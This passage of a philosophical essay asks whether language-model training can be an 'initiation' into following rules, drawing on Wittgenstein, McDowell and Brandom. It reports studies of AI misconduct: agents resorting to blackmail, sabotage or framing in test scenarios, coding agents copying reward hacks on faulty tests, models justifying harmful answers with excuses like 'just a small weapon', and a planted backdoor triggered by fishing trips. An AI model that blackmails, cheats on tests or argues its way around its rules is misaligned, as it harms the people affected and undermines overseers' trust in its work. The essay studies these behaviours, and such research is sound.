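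### Explained values and bare examples

The best evidence in favour of teaching reasons comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where an AI agent, a model acting on its own through tools, could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. On average, it did so in 22 per cent of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 scenes very close to the test, in which the assistant did not take the opportunity. This reduced the figure only to 15 per cent.

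For another set of scenes, the researchers gave the model extra instructions that led it to discuss its values, then left those instructions out of the training examples. The assistant again behaved well in every scene, but now usually explained its decision in ethical terms. Training on these scenes reduced the figure to about 3 per cent.

A third set of conversations was less like the test. In these, a human user faced the dilemma and could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on just 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenes modelled on the test. The misconduct rate was much higher, at 19 per cent, without a late step in preparing the conversations in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

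We would expect a learner who had grasped why blackmail is wrong to behave like this, since she could apply in an office what she had learned while advising a friend. But the examples with reasons also contained more ethical language and showed a more thoughtful assistant, and a model could associate that manner with good conduct in general. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this second explanation because the objection to blackmail is the same whoever does it.

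To test whether the reasons themselves matter, researchers could train a model on answers that are just as long, earnest and ethical in tone, but whose arguments do not support what the assistant does. If these answers worked equally well, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come close to this by keeping the rules the same and changing the reason given for them. They gave the open model gpt-oss-20b one of three constitutions, each with the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and against gaming an evaluation. The first gave no reasons, the second said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from the interests of the United States. After training, the models that had been given reasons could cite those reasons. For example, when asked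 why it had chosen an American company, the model trained on the third constitution cited benefits to America.

The researchers then rewarded some of the models for answering harmful requests that were disguised as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers 8 per cent of the time before this training and 82 per cent after 60 steps. The models with constitutions had reached 60 per cent by then, but after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the original. The rate depended little on which reason a model had learned, or on whether it had learned one at all.

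So these models could state a reason for the rule, but the reason did little to make them follow it. This counts seriously against the reading that favours reasons. Still, the reasons in this experiment were weak. The third constitution forbids helping people cause serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, and even a thoughtful person who refused for that reason might soon give in. Khursheed and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Li and colleagues, in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to twist the rules to excuse breaking them.

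By the end of training, 92 per cent of the harmful answers from models with constitutions came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34 per cent. This may suggest that the models treated the rules as relevant, since otherwise they would not need an excuse for breaking them. Another possible explanation is that the training rewarded harmful answers, and models trained on a lot of text about rules reached those answers by producing more of it. A tester could check whether the excuse affected the answer by asking about a large weapon instead. If it did, the model should refuse more often, because the excuse would no longer fit.

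Training can change the reasons a model gives. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), versions of the LLaMA model explained what they would do in situations involving nepotism or a relationship. The ordinary version's explanations appealed to transparency and honesty. After the model was trained on examples that broke norms, 85 per cent of its explanations appealed to self-interest, such as the risk of disciplinary action. Because the explanations changed along with the model's conduct, the original ones are weak evidence that it had been following the norm for the reasons they gave.

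A different approach is to train models to apply principles they have not seen before. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training in which each request comes with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so the model can't succeed by learning one set of rules. The trained model did well with principles that were not in its training. That is impressive, but a model could achieve some of this by learning to mention a principle and echo its wording. Testing it on pairs of principles that share most of their words but require opposite answers would show whether it was applying them.

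### Adding beyond the training examples

Wittgenstein's pupil went wrong at 1000, just after his exercises stopped. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) start from Kripke's version of the problem and ask whether models extend a rule beyond the numbers they trained on. They trained models to add numbers of up to *n* digits, then tested them on slightly longer ones. In some cases they also gave the model help with the structure of numbers. For example, the "abacus" method labels the place of each digit so that the model can line up the columns, but it gives no help with carrying.

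| Model and method | *n* | Up to *n* digits | 1 or 2 more | 3 or 4 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B, plain text** | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| **Lucie-7B, plain text** | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B, plain text** | 20 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B, abacus** | 20 | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The plain models lost the ability to add almost as soon as the sums were longer than those in their training. A child who can add fifteen-digit numbers may make a slip with sixteen digits, but she doesn't usually lose the ability. The models' failure suggests association, since they had learned what sums of a certain length look like. Yet the abacus labels restored much of the ability without supplying the rule, so part of the problem was keeping track of digits. These models are also small, and their failures don't show what much larger ones can do.

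Barman and colleagues also gave some larger models an explicit rule for addition, which was to add the last digits, carry, and repeat with the remaining digits. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the rule correctly in only 24 of them. With 35 digits, it got 39 sums right. The researchers found the same problem with "all", a word whose meaning should not depend on how many things there are. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Telling it to scan from left to right and change its answer at the first exception helped with short and medium sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

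People also arrive at sums without following the method they were taught, and they lose their place in long lists. A rule-follower who makes such mistakes can usually find them when she checks. A model's errors would therefore be more informative than its percentage of right answers. If the wrong answers fitted some other rule, as the pupil's 1004 did, the model would be in the pupil's position. If they were scattered, and the model corrected them on checking, they would look more like slips. Even perfect results would not refute Kripke's sceptic, who can always point to numbers nobody has tried, whether the results come from a model or a child.

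### A cheat that spread after rejection

In the last section, a girl who had learned to count noticed that she was wrong even though her uncle gave her a sweet for the wrong number. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a similar situation for AI agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They were instructed not to write code just to pass that test, but they could report the fault. The models' weights stayed fixed during these experiments, so the results concern how trained models respond to what they read, not the effects of further training.

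In one experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When they could see in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent did the same. The habit carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty.

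Rejecting cheats did less than one would hope to stop agents from cheating. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with only the label changed, and most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected by the reviewer.

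The label did make a difference, since nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted. Agents often mentioned the acceptance when they explained what they had done, so Vaid suggests that they took it as permission. But an agent that took acceptance as permission should have taken rejection as a reason to stop, and many did not. Vaid's other explanation is that the agents got a method from the record. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the record contained code that passed it. Language models readily imitate text in their context, as one would expect from their pretraining.

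Experiments with warnings come closer to testing the two explanations. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 18 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the warning. The warned agents seem to have responded to a reason. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent still cheated despite a warning. The next step is to replace the rule with an irrelevant complaint, for instance about variable names, in a warning that is equally long and firm. If that stopped as many agents, the reason in the original warning was not what stopped them.

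One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, much as the girl noticed the seventh spoon while eating her sweet. It might have understood what the rule was for, or its training might have firmly tied this kind of situation to this kind of report. A tester could find out which by telling it that the test was faulty on purpose and that the team needed code that passed it to try out a cheating detector. A model that had grasped the point of the rule should then write the code.

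## The case that language model training cannot be initiation

A model that wrote the cheating code once it learned that the team had an honest use for it would have passed a hard test. Fenoglio (*Asymmetric Communication*, 2026) argues that no such test could show that a model takes part in giving and asking for reasons, because that depends on its position among people and not on its abilities. Other writers doubt on other grounds that training could be initiation, however well the model behaves afterwards. Some of these arguments would apply to any kind of training, and others apply only to the kind that developers use now.

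### A learner without a childhood

McDowell's account of upbringing supplies the shortest argument. Upbringing completes the growth of an animal whose nature includes the potential to respond to reasons. A language model is not an animal, and before pretraining its weights are random numbers. Its training therefore has no first nature to complete, and on this account initiation is the completion of a first nature. (McDowell was writing about human beings in 1994 and did not draw this conclusion himself.)

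Random weights have potential too, in the sense that training can turn them into something that discusses Aristotle. But this is more like the potential of a lump of clay to become a pot, which depends on a potter making it into one. A baby's potential is more like that of an acorn, which grows into an oak by itself if it has soil and water, because babies learn to talk in almost any family that talks to them.

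It isn't obvious why this should matter. If "initiation" means the upbringing of a creature that grows, the argument is sound, but only as a point about the word. It would also follow that nobody could initiate a visitor from a planet where parents build their children, even if she learned English here and went on to take part in our arguments. Wittgenstein made a similar remark about thinking. In the *Investigations*, he considers the protest that a machine surely cannot think, and replies that this is not an empirical statement, because we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think. He was describing how people use the word, and he left open how much like a human being a thing has to be.

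Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, questions some philosophers' belief that they can decide which concepts make sense before any science begins. He asks how anyone is supposed to evaluate such decisions if facts about the world cannot count for or against them. He prefers to think of concepts as travelling from one area of use to another, and his example is "understanding" as people now apply it to generative AI. "Initiation" has already travelled from religious rites to classrooms, so its older uses can't settle whether it may travel further.

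To turn the definition into a reason, McDowell's followers would have to name something that only a first nature could do for a learner. A first nature gives a child reactions that her teachers can build on, such as looking where somebody points. But a pretrained model also has tendencies that later training can build on, even if they came from earlier training. A child's nature also explains why her first lessons count as initiation even if they never succeed, because children normally do learn. The earliest language models had no normal course of development, so nobody could have said that they normally learn.

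Need is the best candidate for something that initiation requires and a model lacks. The girl who lent her glove to the boy with cold hands had been cold herself. A model has never been cold, and perhaps it can only repeat that cold hands are a reason to help, without seeing that they are. But people born unable to feel pain can learn that another person's pain is a reason to stop hurting him. They have other needs, so their case shows only that someone can recognise a reason without having felt the particular need behind it.

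The strongest reply is that McDowell needed only one natural way of acquiring reason to show that it isn't supernatural. The fact that children acquire it by growing up doesn't show that nothing could acquire it another way. Fenoglio points out that aeroplanes fly without replicating birds, to warn against assuming that machines which do what people do must share their nature. But his example also supports the reply, because aeroplanes really do fly, even though they don't acquire flight by growing up as birds do.

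### Calculating outside a practice

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines that such a machine has come into existence by accident, and that an animal walks over its keys and it gives the product of 25 and 20. The number is right, but nobody had set a problem, and nobody will use the answer. Wittgenstein says it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also used outside mathematics, or "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), as when people count bricks or divide a bill. Without such uses there would only be a game with signs.

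Another of Wittgenstein's examples uses human beings instead of a machine. A god creates an exact copy of part of England in the middle of a wilderness, and it exists for two minutes. Children are in school, people are at work, and one man does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. He asks whether we should say that this man is calculating, and whether we could imagine a past and a continuation of those two minutes that would make us call what the man is doing something quite different.

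He leaves these as questions. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, thinks the two-minute man obviously does not calculate, because no practice of mathematics surrounds him. Lyre then asks the same question about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. It learned from millions of moves by human players and then by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat the original 100 games to none.

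Lyre concludes that on Wittgenstein's view AlphaGo does not play Go, because it takes no part in the public practice of the game. Without such a practice, nobody could check the rules from outside, and they would not be rules. Lyre reaches this conclusion despite at first finding nothing that AlphaGo lacks. The word "tree" refers to trees, and no rule of grammar determines this, so a program that had learned only grammar would be missing something. But a Go stone, like a knight in chess, doesn't refer to anything. Its role in the game is all the meaning it has, and a program can master that role.

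This argument moves too quickly from the wilderness to the tournament. AlphaGo had plenty of practice around it. Its opponent would have objected to an illegal move, and when its 37th move in the second game went against ancient wisdom, experts argued about it and later saw that it had decided the game. These surroundings are enough to make what happened on the board a game of Go, but they don't settle whether AlphaGo was one of the players. A pocket calculator on a shop counter is also surrounded by a practice, yet most people would say that the shopkeeper calculates with it. So the two-minute country shows that calculating requires more than the right outputs, but surrounding a machine with a practice isn't enough to make it a participant.

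Lyre has his own reply for language models. Translation programs learn from texts by people who live in a practice, and he thinks this gives the programs an indirect social grounding, which he calls parasitic. He thinks grounding comes in degrees. In 2019, he imagined a system that would combine the knowledge in internet text with the conversational skill of Google Duplex, a program that phoned restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings and said "hmm" and "uh" in the right places. He thought such a system could become a real part of the language community, and he saw no convincing reason to deny that its words would have meaning. Today's chatbots come close to that description. If a user asks one for a cake recipe and then objects that she has no eggs, it gives her a different recipe, whereas AlphaGo could not have replied to an objection.

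But a conversation with a chatbot may not last much longer than the imaginary country. If the country had lasted another minute, the mathematician might have found a slip and corrected it, and we would be more willing to say that he had been calculating all along. A chatbot can also correct a slip a minute later. If it keeps nothing from the conversation, though, nobody can come back the following week and ask it about the cake.

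### Who settles what counts as a move

Fenoglio accepts that people communicate with language models, but he thinks that a model only supplies candidate moves and that people alone settle their normative status. His argument builds on Brandom's picture of speakers who keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. His three conditions are that the receiver alone enforces correctness, that human beings alone are accountable, and that an output has standing only if people take it up. Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that she can cancel her booking free of charge. She decides whether this answers her question. If the statement is false, the hotel has to honour it or apologise. If nobody had read the message, it would have had no standing.

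Giving reasons means taking part in a practice where others can challenge you, impose sanctions on you and withdraw your entitlements, and where you can do the same to them. A chatbot that invents a fact has therefore not made a mistake, because it never undertook a commitment. If models talk only to each other, their messages have no meaning until a person receives them. In Fenoglio's view, more capable models would not change any of this, but would only make it easier to forget.

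Fenoglio says that no behavioural evidence could show that a model occupies such a position, and that he intends his view to have this consequence. Yet some models already seem to enforce correctness. In Vaid's experiments, for example, an AI reviewer rejected other agents' cheats. Fenoglio can answer that the reviewer's verdicts counted only because people had set it up and would read the results. But a magistrate's verdicts also count only because a legislature set up the court, and the magistrate is still judging.

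A comparison with children is a stronger objection, because all three of Fenoglio's conditions also hold for a one-year-old. Her father settles whether "kitty" was the right word, her parents pay for the vase she breaks, and her sounds count as remarks only if somebody takes them that way. If asymmetry ruled out initiation, nobody could initiate a child. Initiation begins in asymmetry, so it is better to ask whether the asymmetry is shrinking. Fenoglio insists that a model could never initiate itself, but a child couldn't either, because she needs people who are prepared to start holding her to what she says.

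He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a standing. Suppose a parliament makes chatbots liable for their promises and gives each one a bank account from which courts can take fines. If this arrangement were enough to make a chatbot a participant, it would also be enough for a parrot. If it is not enough, the chatbot must also be able to do something the parrot can't, such as see what follows from its promise. Tests of capability are then relevant, even though passing them would not confer a standing.

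Fenoglio's remarks on preference training need a similar correction. He writes that a model trained in this way has not internalised the reasons why people preferred certain answers, because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". This objection is strange coming from a follower of Wittgenstein and Brandom, who don't think that reasons reside inside people. His better point is that preference training constrains a model's answers without offering it reasons. That is true of a reward model's scores, but not of every kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, trained Claude on texts that explain why it should behave in certain ways. It is still uncertain whether such explanations work as reasons, and finding out requires the experiments that Fenoglio's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

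### Music for a mood

Other writers look for the obstacle in how people treat chatbots. In *Alone Together*, Beran (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for songs with a quality he called "melancholic euphoria", such as Stereolab's "Pack Yr Romantic Mind". An early version suggested Radiohead's "Karma Police", which he considers a great song but beside the point. A later version did somewhat better, but he already knew its best suggestions. He rephrased the request several times, which eventually became tedious.

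Beran's friends don't always make better suggestions than ChatGPT, and they can't define melancholic euphoria either. But when a friend proposes something absurd, he can laugh, ask why they don't just put on the country singer Ricky Skaggs, and keep looking. He thinks the difference is trust, by which he means something that runs through the whole way people deal with each other, not a feeling. Friends take it for granted that the other is trying to say something, even when neither yet knows quite what. A friend's silly tip is a mistake because it has a place among shared customs, whereas the same words from a chatbot remain "in a vacuum". ChatGPT could press him to be clearer if he told it to, but he doubts that this would really be pressing him. He compares it to Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check whether its report is true.

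Beran's example of the phrase "melancholic euphoria" shows how a new standard can come into being, although he is not writing about training. The phrase has no settled use. If it ever gets one, it will be because people kept suggesting songs to each other and put up with each other's failures. Someone who gives up on a partner after three bad suggestions can't initiate the partner into anything. So one could argue that correction works as initiation only where people hold the learner to a standard and let the learner hold them to it, and that people do not yet have this relationship with chatbots.

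Wittgenstein wrote that his attitude towards another person was an attitude towards a soul, and that he was not of the *opinion* that the man had one. He meant that we don't collect evidence that our friends have minds before we sympathise with them. S. Williams (not the Meredith Williams who wrote about courtesy) applied this to people who mourn for a chatbot, in *Understanding Grieving for a Chatbot Using Two Concepts From Wittgenstein* (2025). As Beran summarises it, Williams argues that relating to chatbots as persons is only a derivative, "parasitic" case of that attitude. In a 2026 article on AI and ordinary language, Paul Standish suggests that people who describe AI as thinking may underrate the part that feeling plays in thought. He adds that this way of talking may change what people mean by "thinking" when they talk about each other.

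A derivative attitude can still be the right one to start with. A father who answers his baby's babble as if it were a remark is borrowing from how he talks with adults, and his attitude is justified, if at all, by what the baby can grow into. A child's attitude to her doll is also borrowed, but the doll can't grow into a speaker. So the fact that people borrow their attitude to chatbots from their attitude to each other doesn't show whether chatbots are more like the baby or the doll. The strength of the attitude doesn't show this either, since people could sincerely mourn a parrot they had wrongly taken for a speaker.

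Beran also cites an argument by Pelland, Trächtler and Love that people and models share too little for anyone to interpret a model's mistakes as systematic. If they were right, nobody could correct a model as a teacher corrects a pupil who has misunderstood a rule. But some models do make systematic mistakes. The model trained on recipes with poisoned fish, for example, misbehaved with a user on a fishing trip but not with one on a road trip. Admittedly, the researchers knew where to look only because they had planted the pattern. A parent can often guess what a child has misunderstood without such help, and that probably does depend on having been a child.

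Beran says that people still lack the concepts and imagination for a different attitude toward chatbots, and that trust would have to be built. He doesn't claim to have found a limit on what chatbots can do. His evidence is also limited to one listener with an unusually elusive request. ChatGPT did lead him to one real discovery, the singer Barbara Morgenstern, whose name came up when he was asking about something else.

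### Whether correction can matter to a model

Fenoglio mentions in passing that a model has "no stake in the interaction". Decades earlier, the American philosopher John Haugeland made the same complaint about computers, saying that they don't give a damn. This complaint leads to what may be the most serious argument. To take something as a correction, a learner has to mind being wrong. It can mind only if something matters to it, and nothing matters to a model. Training can therefore change a model, as tuning changes a piano string, but cannot correct it.

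However, things can matter to a learner in different ways. Grain matters to a hungry pigeon, but the pigeon never regards a peck as a mistake. The sweet mattered to the girl whose uncle rewarded her for miscounting the spoons, but it gave her a motive to leave the mistake alone. She needed to care about getting the number right, and a person can care about that without caring much about their own welfare. A dying mathematician who no longer cares what happens to her may still cross out a bad step in a proof. So hunger and pain are not enough to make correction possible, and it isn't clear that they are necessary.

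A defender of the argument will say that other things mattered to the mathematician before she came to care about proofs. She wanted milk, and wanted her mother to look at the dog, long before she wanted to be right. That seems true of everyone we know. But it is a claim about how her concern began, and a concern can continue after the wants that produced it are gone, as it did in the woman who learned her tables for sweets. A concern for getting things right that never grew out of any wants is harder to imagine, though that may only be because we have never encountered one.

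A model's behaviour doesn't settle whether anything matters to it. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported the faulty test because something like getting it right mattered to it, or because training had tied reports to situations of that kind. When a child does the same, we have other evidence that she cares, since she has a body like ours and we remember caring at her age. Nobody has evidence of that sort about a model, so the premise that nothing matters to it is neither proved nor disproved.

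Another version of the argument doesn't depend on what models feel. Reinforcement learning makes lasting changes to the model, but it gives the model a score and never an objection to consider alongside its answer. In a conversation, a user can point out an error and the model can accept or dispute the criticism, but the weights normally stay the same. When a father tells his daughter that an orange isn't red, he raises an objection and makes a lasting change in her at the same time.

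This is a good argument against much of today's training, but developers could remove the fault. Some chatbots already keep notes on earlier conversations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite answers to fit its constitution and then trained on the new versions, which partly turns criticism into lasting change. A developer could go further and let a model dispute a correction before it changes the weights, and drop the correction if the model's objection was sound.

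### A librarian made of weights

Suppose a town library uses a model that remembers its conversations for years. In March it tells a reader that a book is out of print. In June she tells it she has found a new copy in a shop. The model can look up what it said, find out that its catalogue was old, and check two catalogues next time. Lasting memory is enough to answer the comparison with the two-minute country, and it gives people someone, or something, to come back to.

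Suppose also that the library gives the model a social role. The model decides whether readers have to pay fines, and readers can appeal to a committee, which can take the job away if the model is careless. The model can also report a committee member who keeps books too long. It now assesses people as well as answering to them, so Fenoglio's three conditions no longer describe its position. After ten years the readers may trust it much as they trust the other librarians. Beran doesn't expect dealings with AI ever to be exactly like those between people, but he thinks they could become similarly rich. The arguments from form of life, asymmetry and attitude therefore count mainly against models without a memory or a role, not against every possible training.

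A body would help only to a limited extent. It would let the librarian look where a child points and fetch the book she means, and Beran suspects that a body people can relate to is part of what makes trust come easily. But people trust pen friends they have never seen, and a body would not give the librarian a childhood. Anyone who *defines* initiation as the completion of an animal's nature will still deny that the library has initiated the librarian, whatever the librarian does.

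The argument from stakes still holds after these changes. The committee can dismiss the librarian, but dismissal is a sanction only if the job matters to the librarian. Engineers could give the librarian a battery and make it go to the charger when the charge is low. It would then have something to lose, but the loss need not matter to it, just as running out of power doesn't matter to a phone.

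## The case that language model training could be initiation

Several philosophers and computer scientists start from how language models learn, and not from what, if anything, matters to a model.

### Starting from drill

The simplest argument borrows from Wittgenstein. If drill doesn't stop a child from coming to follow rules, we can't conclude that a model never will just because it was trained with rewards and penalties.

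Critics will reply that the child brought more to the drill than a model does, such as a readiness to look where her father pointed.

A language model's training runs in almost the opposite order to a child's. A child plays, points and quarrels with people for a year or so before she has many words, and she needs several more years to follow an argument. A pretrained model can continue an argument about Aristotle before anyone has asked it a question. Developers start to reward its answers only after pretraining, so the rewards act on something that, unlike a one-year-old, can already produce reasons for and against those answers.

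But this reversal also weakens the comparison. Wittgenstein's drill gets a beginner started because it relies on natural reactions and requires no understanding. In a language model, pretraining, which isn't drill, has to get the model started. The argument from drill therefore needs support from an account of what the training instils.

### Trainers who know the rules

On Sellars's view, a beginner's behaviour fits a pattern because people who know how things ought to be have reinforced whatever conformed to it. That is a fair description of preference training. A judge who prefers "the sock is red, so it isn't green all over" to "the sock is red and green all over" knows how these words ought to combine, and the training makes the first kind of answer more likely. Sellars also wanted words to connect with things and actions. A model that handles only text lacks those connections, but many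 current models also take in pictures and act through tools.

So a model can meet Sellars's first condition, as can the pigeon in the box. His second condition is harder to meet, because the learner has to become someone who holds herself and others to the rules.

Models already judge one another, as the AI reviewer did in the experiments on cheating. But to hold others to a rule, a reviewer would also have to apply the rule to itself. A tester could check this by including one of the reviewer's own earlier programs, containing the same cheat, among the programs under review and seeing whether the reviewer rejected it too. The reviewer should also reject a cheat that an earlier reviewer had praised, since otherwise it may only be following what others approve of.

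The model under review must also take part in this. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), inspired by Sellars, stresses that judgments about whether a norm applies are necessarily public. When a girl tells her little brother that an orange isn't red, he can answer that this one is a blood orange. If one model's score goes straight into another model's training, the second model changes without a chance to answer. Developers could let the two exchange objections first. Sellars's second condition therefore isn't obviously out of reach, but most current training omits the exchange it requires.

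### Text that records corrections

A third argument starts from the pretraining text, much of which consists of people giving reasons and finding fault with them, in court judgments, book reviews and quarrels on internet forums. If someone on a forum writes that whales are fish, a second person might object that whales have lungs, and the first might reply that lungfish have lungs too. To predict the next message well, a model must have learned that this reply deals with the objection, and that a further objection needs a new point, such as that whales suckle their young. Millions of these exchanges could teach a model what counts as a reason for what, which is roughly what McDowell thinks a child gets from learning a language. Later training, such as Anthropic's training on its constitution, adds reasons for the model's own conduct.

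Yet someone can know a practice thoroughly from its records without having a place in it. A woman who has read every debate in a parliament may be able to predict how any member will answer a question, but she cannot vote there. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that taking part in norms requires experience, intentionality and accountability, whereas a model is something that people use within their own normative practices. On this view, the model inherits its apparent skill with words from the people who wrote its training text, so the skill is not its own achievement.

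Every child inherits her language too, so inheritance can't be the whole objection. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* also argues from simplicity that we shouldn't credit a system with understanding if matching patterns in human text is enough to explain what it does. But pattern matching may not be enough. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against a "redescription fallacy" of concluding that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. We can't tell from the training goal alone what the model had to learn to reach it. We need experiments to find out whether it learned how reasons bear on claims or only which phrases tend to follow which.

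The point about accountability is harder to answer. In pretraining, a model has to predict both sides of the quarrel about whales, and it incurs a loss for failing to predict the mistake just as it does for failing to predict the correction. The people in the text hold one another to standards, but nobody in pretraining holds the model to them. Still, if the reader of parliamentary debates won an election, she would need few further lessons. Pretraining could likewise do much of the teaching that an initiation requires without being one.

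### Meaning as a role in inference

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models better than its main rivals do. On Brandom's theory, the meaning of a sentence depends on what follows from it and what it follows from. Like Sellars, he thinks that people infer "this is a fruit" directly from "this is an apple", without a hidden premise that all apples are fruit. A language model learns this inference from the way people write about apples, without the rules of logic that programmers wrote into older AI systems.

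Brandom's theory also seems to suit a system that knows the world only through text. Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing every "apples are red" in the training text with "apples are rainbow-coloured". The model would then probably say that apples are rainbow-coloured. They conclude that truth, for a model, is a matter of consensus between it and those it talks to. They also count it as a sanction in Brandom's sense when a judge in preference training marks an answer down, and add that models can now evaluate one another without people.

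If Arai and Tsugawa were right, models would already share a practice in which answers are correct or incorrect. But a low score doesn't change what the model is entitled to do next, so it is more like the beatings in Brandom's example of a tribe than like exclusion from the tribe's festival. Arai and Tsugawa also write that when a model calls a statement true, this indicates its internal state of commitment. For Brandom, a speaker's commitment depends on what others may hold her to, so it isn't a state inside her.

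The example of the rainbow-coloured apples makes the problem worse for a consensus theory. Everybody the model has read agrees about apples, so it is hard to explain by consensus why the model is wrong. This is McDowell's objection to communal agreement, and a consensus theory gives up Brandom's protection against it.

Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that they have not established on what grounds a model could count as rational in Brandom's sense. Their best point, about apples and fruit, shows how a learner could pick up inferences without anyone stating a rule. Millière and Buckner, discussing a similar theory, doubt that the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles, since they may only simulate such roles and lack their "normative force". A speaker who calls a sock red has to accept that it is coloured, however unlikely she is to say so. We would learn more about a model from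 how it handles its own contradictions than from counting its correct inferences. If it detects that two of its statements conflict, it should withdraw one and be able to give a reason for keeping the other.

### Whether the critics are biased

Perhaps critics demand these things only because human speakers have them. Abdel-Rahman (2024) makes a similar charge against Brandom and the linguist Noam Chomsky in *The Forms of Artificially Intelligent Life*. According to Beran's summary, the chapter uses Wittgenstein to criticise the unjustified human-centred picture of intelligence behind their objections to AI. Many hearing people once made this sort of mistake about deaf people's signing, which they thought was only a poor substitute for language because every language they knew of was spoken.

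Critics can reply that a requirement may be human-centred and still be correct. In *The Metonymical Trap*, Boisseau (2024) argues that physical descriptions apply literally to both people and machines, but that intellectual ones apply literally only to people. A robot and a porter can both literally lift a suitcase, but we speak metonymically when we say that a computer has worked out the bill, just as we do when we say that the White House has denied a rumour. If that were so, no experiment could show that a model had followed a rule. That is a strong conclusion to rest on a claim about how people use words, particularly as their use of these words is changing.

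The charge of bias also doesn't address part of Brandom's case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom treats AI as the claim that a computer could do whatever is needed to use a language. One of his reasons for doubting this has nothing to do with human bodies or upbringing. *A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* illustrates it with the example of a match. If someone strikes a dry, well-made match, we can usually infer that it lit. We can't infer this if the match was in a strong electromagnetic field. If it was also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields, we can infer it again, but not if the room also had no oxygen. Almost any fact could matter to an inference, so a programmer could never list them all.

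That objection isn't biased, because it would apply equally to a computer and a visitor from another planet. But it has lost some of its force, since nobody has to list the facts for a language model, and current models can usually say whether the match would light. Abdel-Rahman's argument is most useful as a reason to ask, of each requirement, whether a practice of giving reasons would break down without it. Lasting memory is probably necessary for some practices, but having had a childhood probably isn't.

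### Signals that nobody designed

All of these arguments concern systems that learn from human text, so a critic can always say that any norms they show are borrowed. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, June 2026) reports an experiment with small networks trained without any text. The networks worked in pairs. Each had a private number from 0 to 2, which it received only at the first of ten steps. At every step it had to choose one action that depended on its own number and another that depended on its partner's. It could send its partner one of six meaningless signals or stay silent. Both networks earned a reward when their actions were correct, and each signal carried a small penalty for its sender.

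After training, the agents chose the right action for their partner's number 91 per cent of the time when they could signal and 33 per cent when they couldn't, no better than guessing. The researchers trained ten pairs separately, and no two pairs developed the same code. When agents from different pairs had to work together, signalling made their performance worse in 51 of 90 combinations. So a signal that is right in one pair can be wrong in another, just as the same sound can mean different things in two languages.

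Each agent also received a copy of its own last signal, which sometimes arrived garbled. When Wu and Xiao falsified only that copy, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to signal again at the next step, though nobody had programmed it to check. The effect disappeared in a control condition where agents had trained with copies from unrelated rounds. The agents' internal states encoded the signal an agent had meant to send, even when a different one had gone out.

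This resembles the behaviour of the babies who pointed again when an adult looked the wrong way, and it is weak evidence of a norm for the same reason. The agent's reaction shrank from 36 percentage points after the first step to 3 after the third, by which time its partner could usually identify the number and a repair would help little. People also leave slips uncorrected when they no longer matter, but they can still recognise them as slips.

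More importantly, the agents did not correct one another. In the main condition, changing the partner's signal did not make an agent more likely to speak. Bees also share a code without correcting one another's dances. The designers had also decided what earned a reward, and the weights stayed fixed during the tests, so the agents couldn't revise their code. Better evidence would be one agent misusing a signal, the other objecting despite some disadvantage to itself, and the first changing its use from then on. The experiment does show that agents can develop a shared code, and some checking of their own messages, without any human text.

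### Between speaker and tool

A model might take part in human practices in a limited or second-hand way. Fenoglio already allows it a limited part, in which it supplies moves under what he calls "receiver-induced rules".

Other philosophers ask only whether a model's words mean anything. Millière and Buckner describe Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's view that a model's words mean something because they derive from texts by people who meant something, much as a photocopied letter keeps the meaning of the original. But a model can also invent names, for instance for the parts of a picture it has just made out of typed characters, and it can't have inherited those names. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a model has intentions if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think that a model's words can refer to things if we count the model as a member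 of the community whose words it uses.

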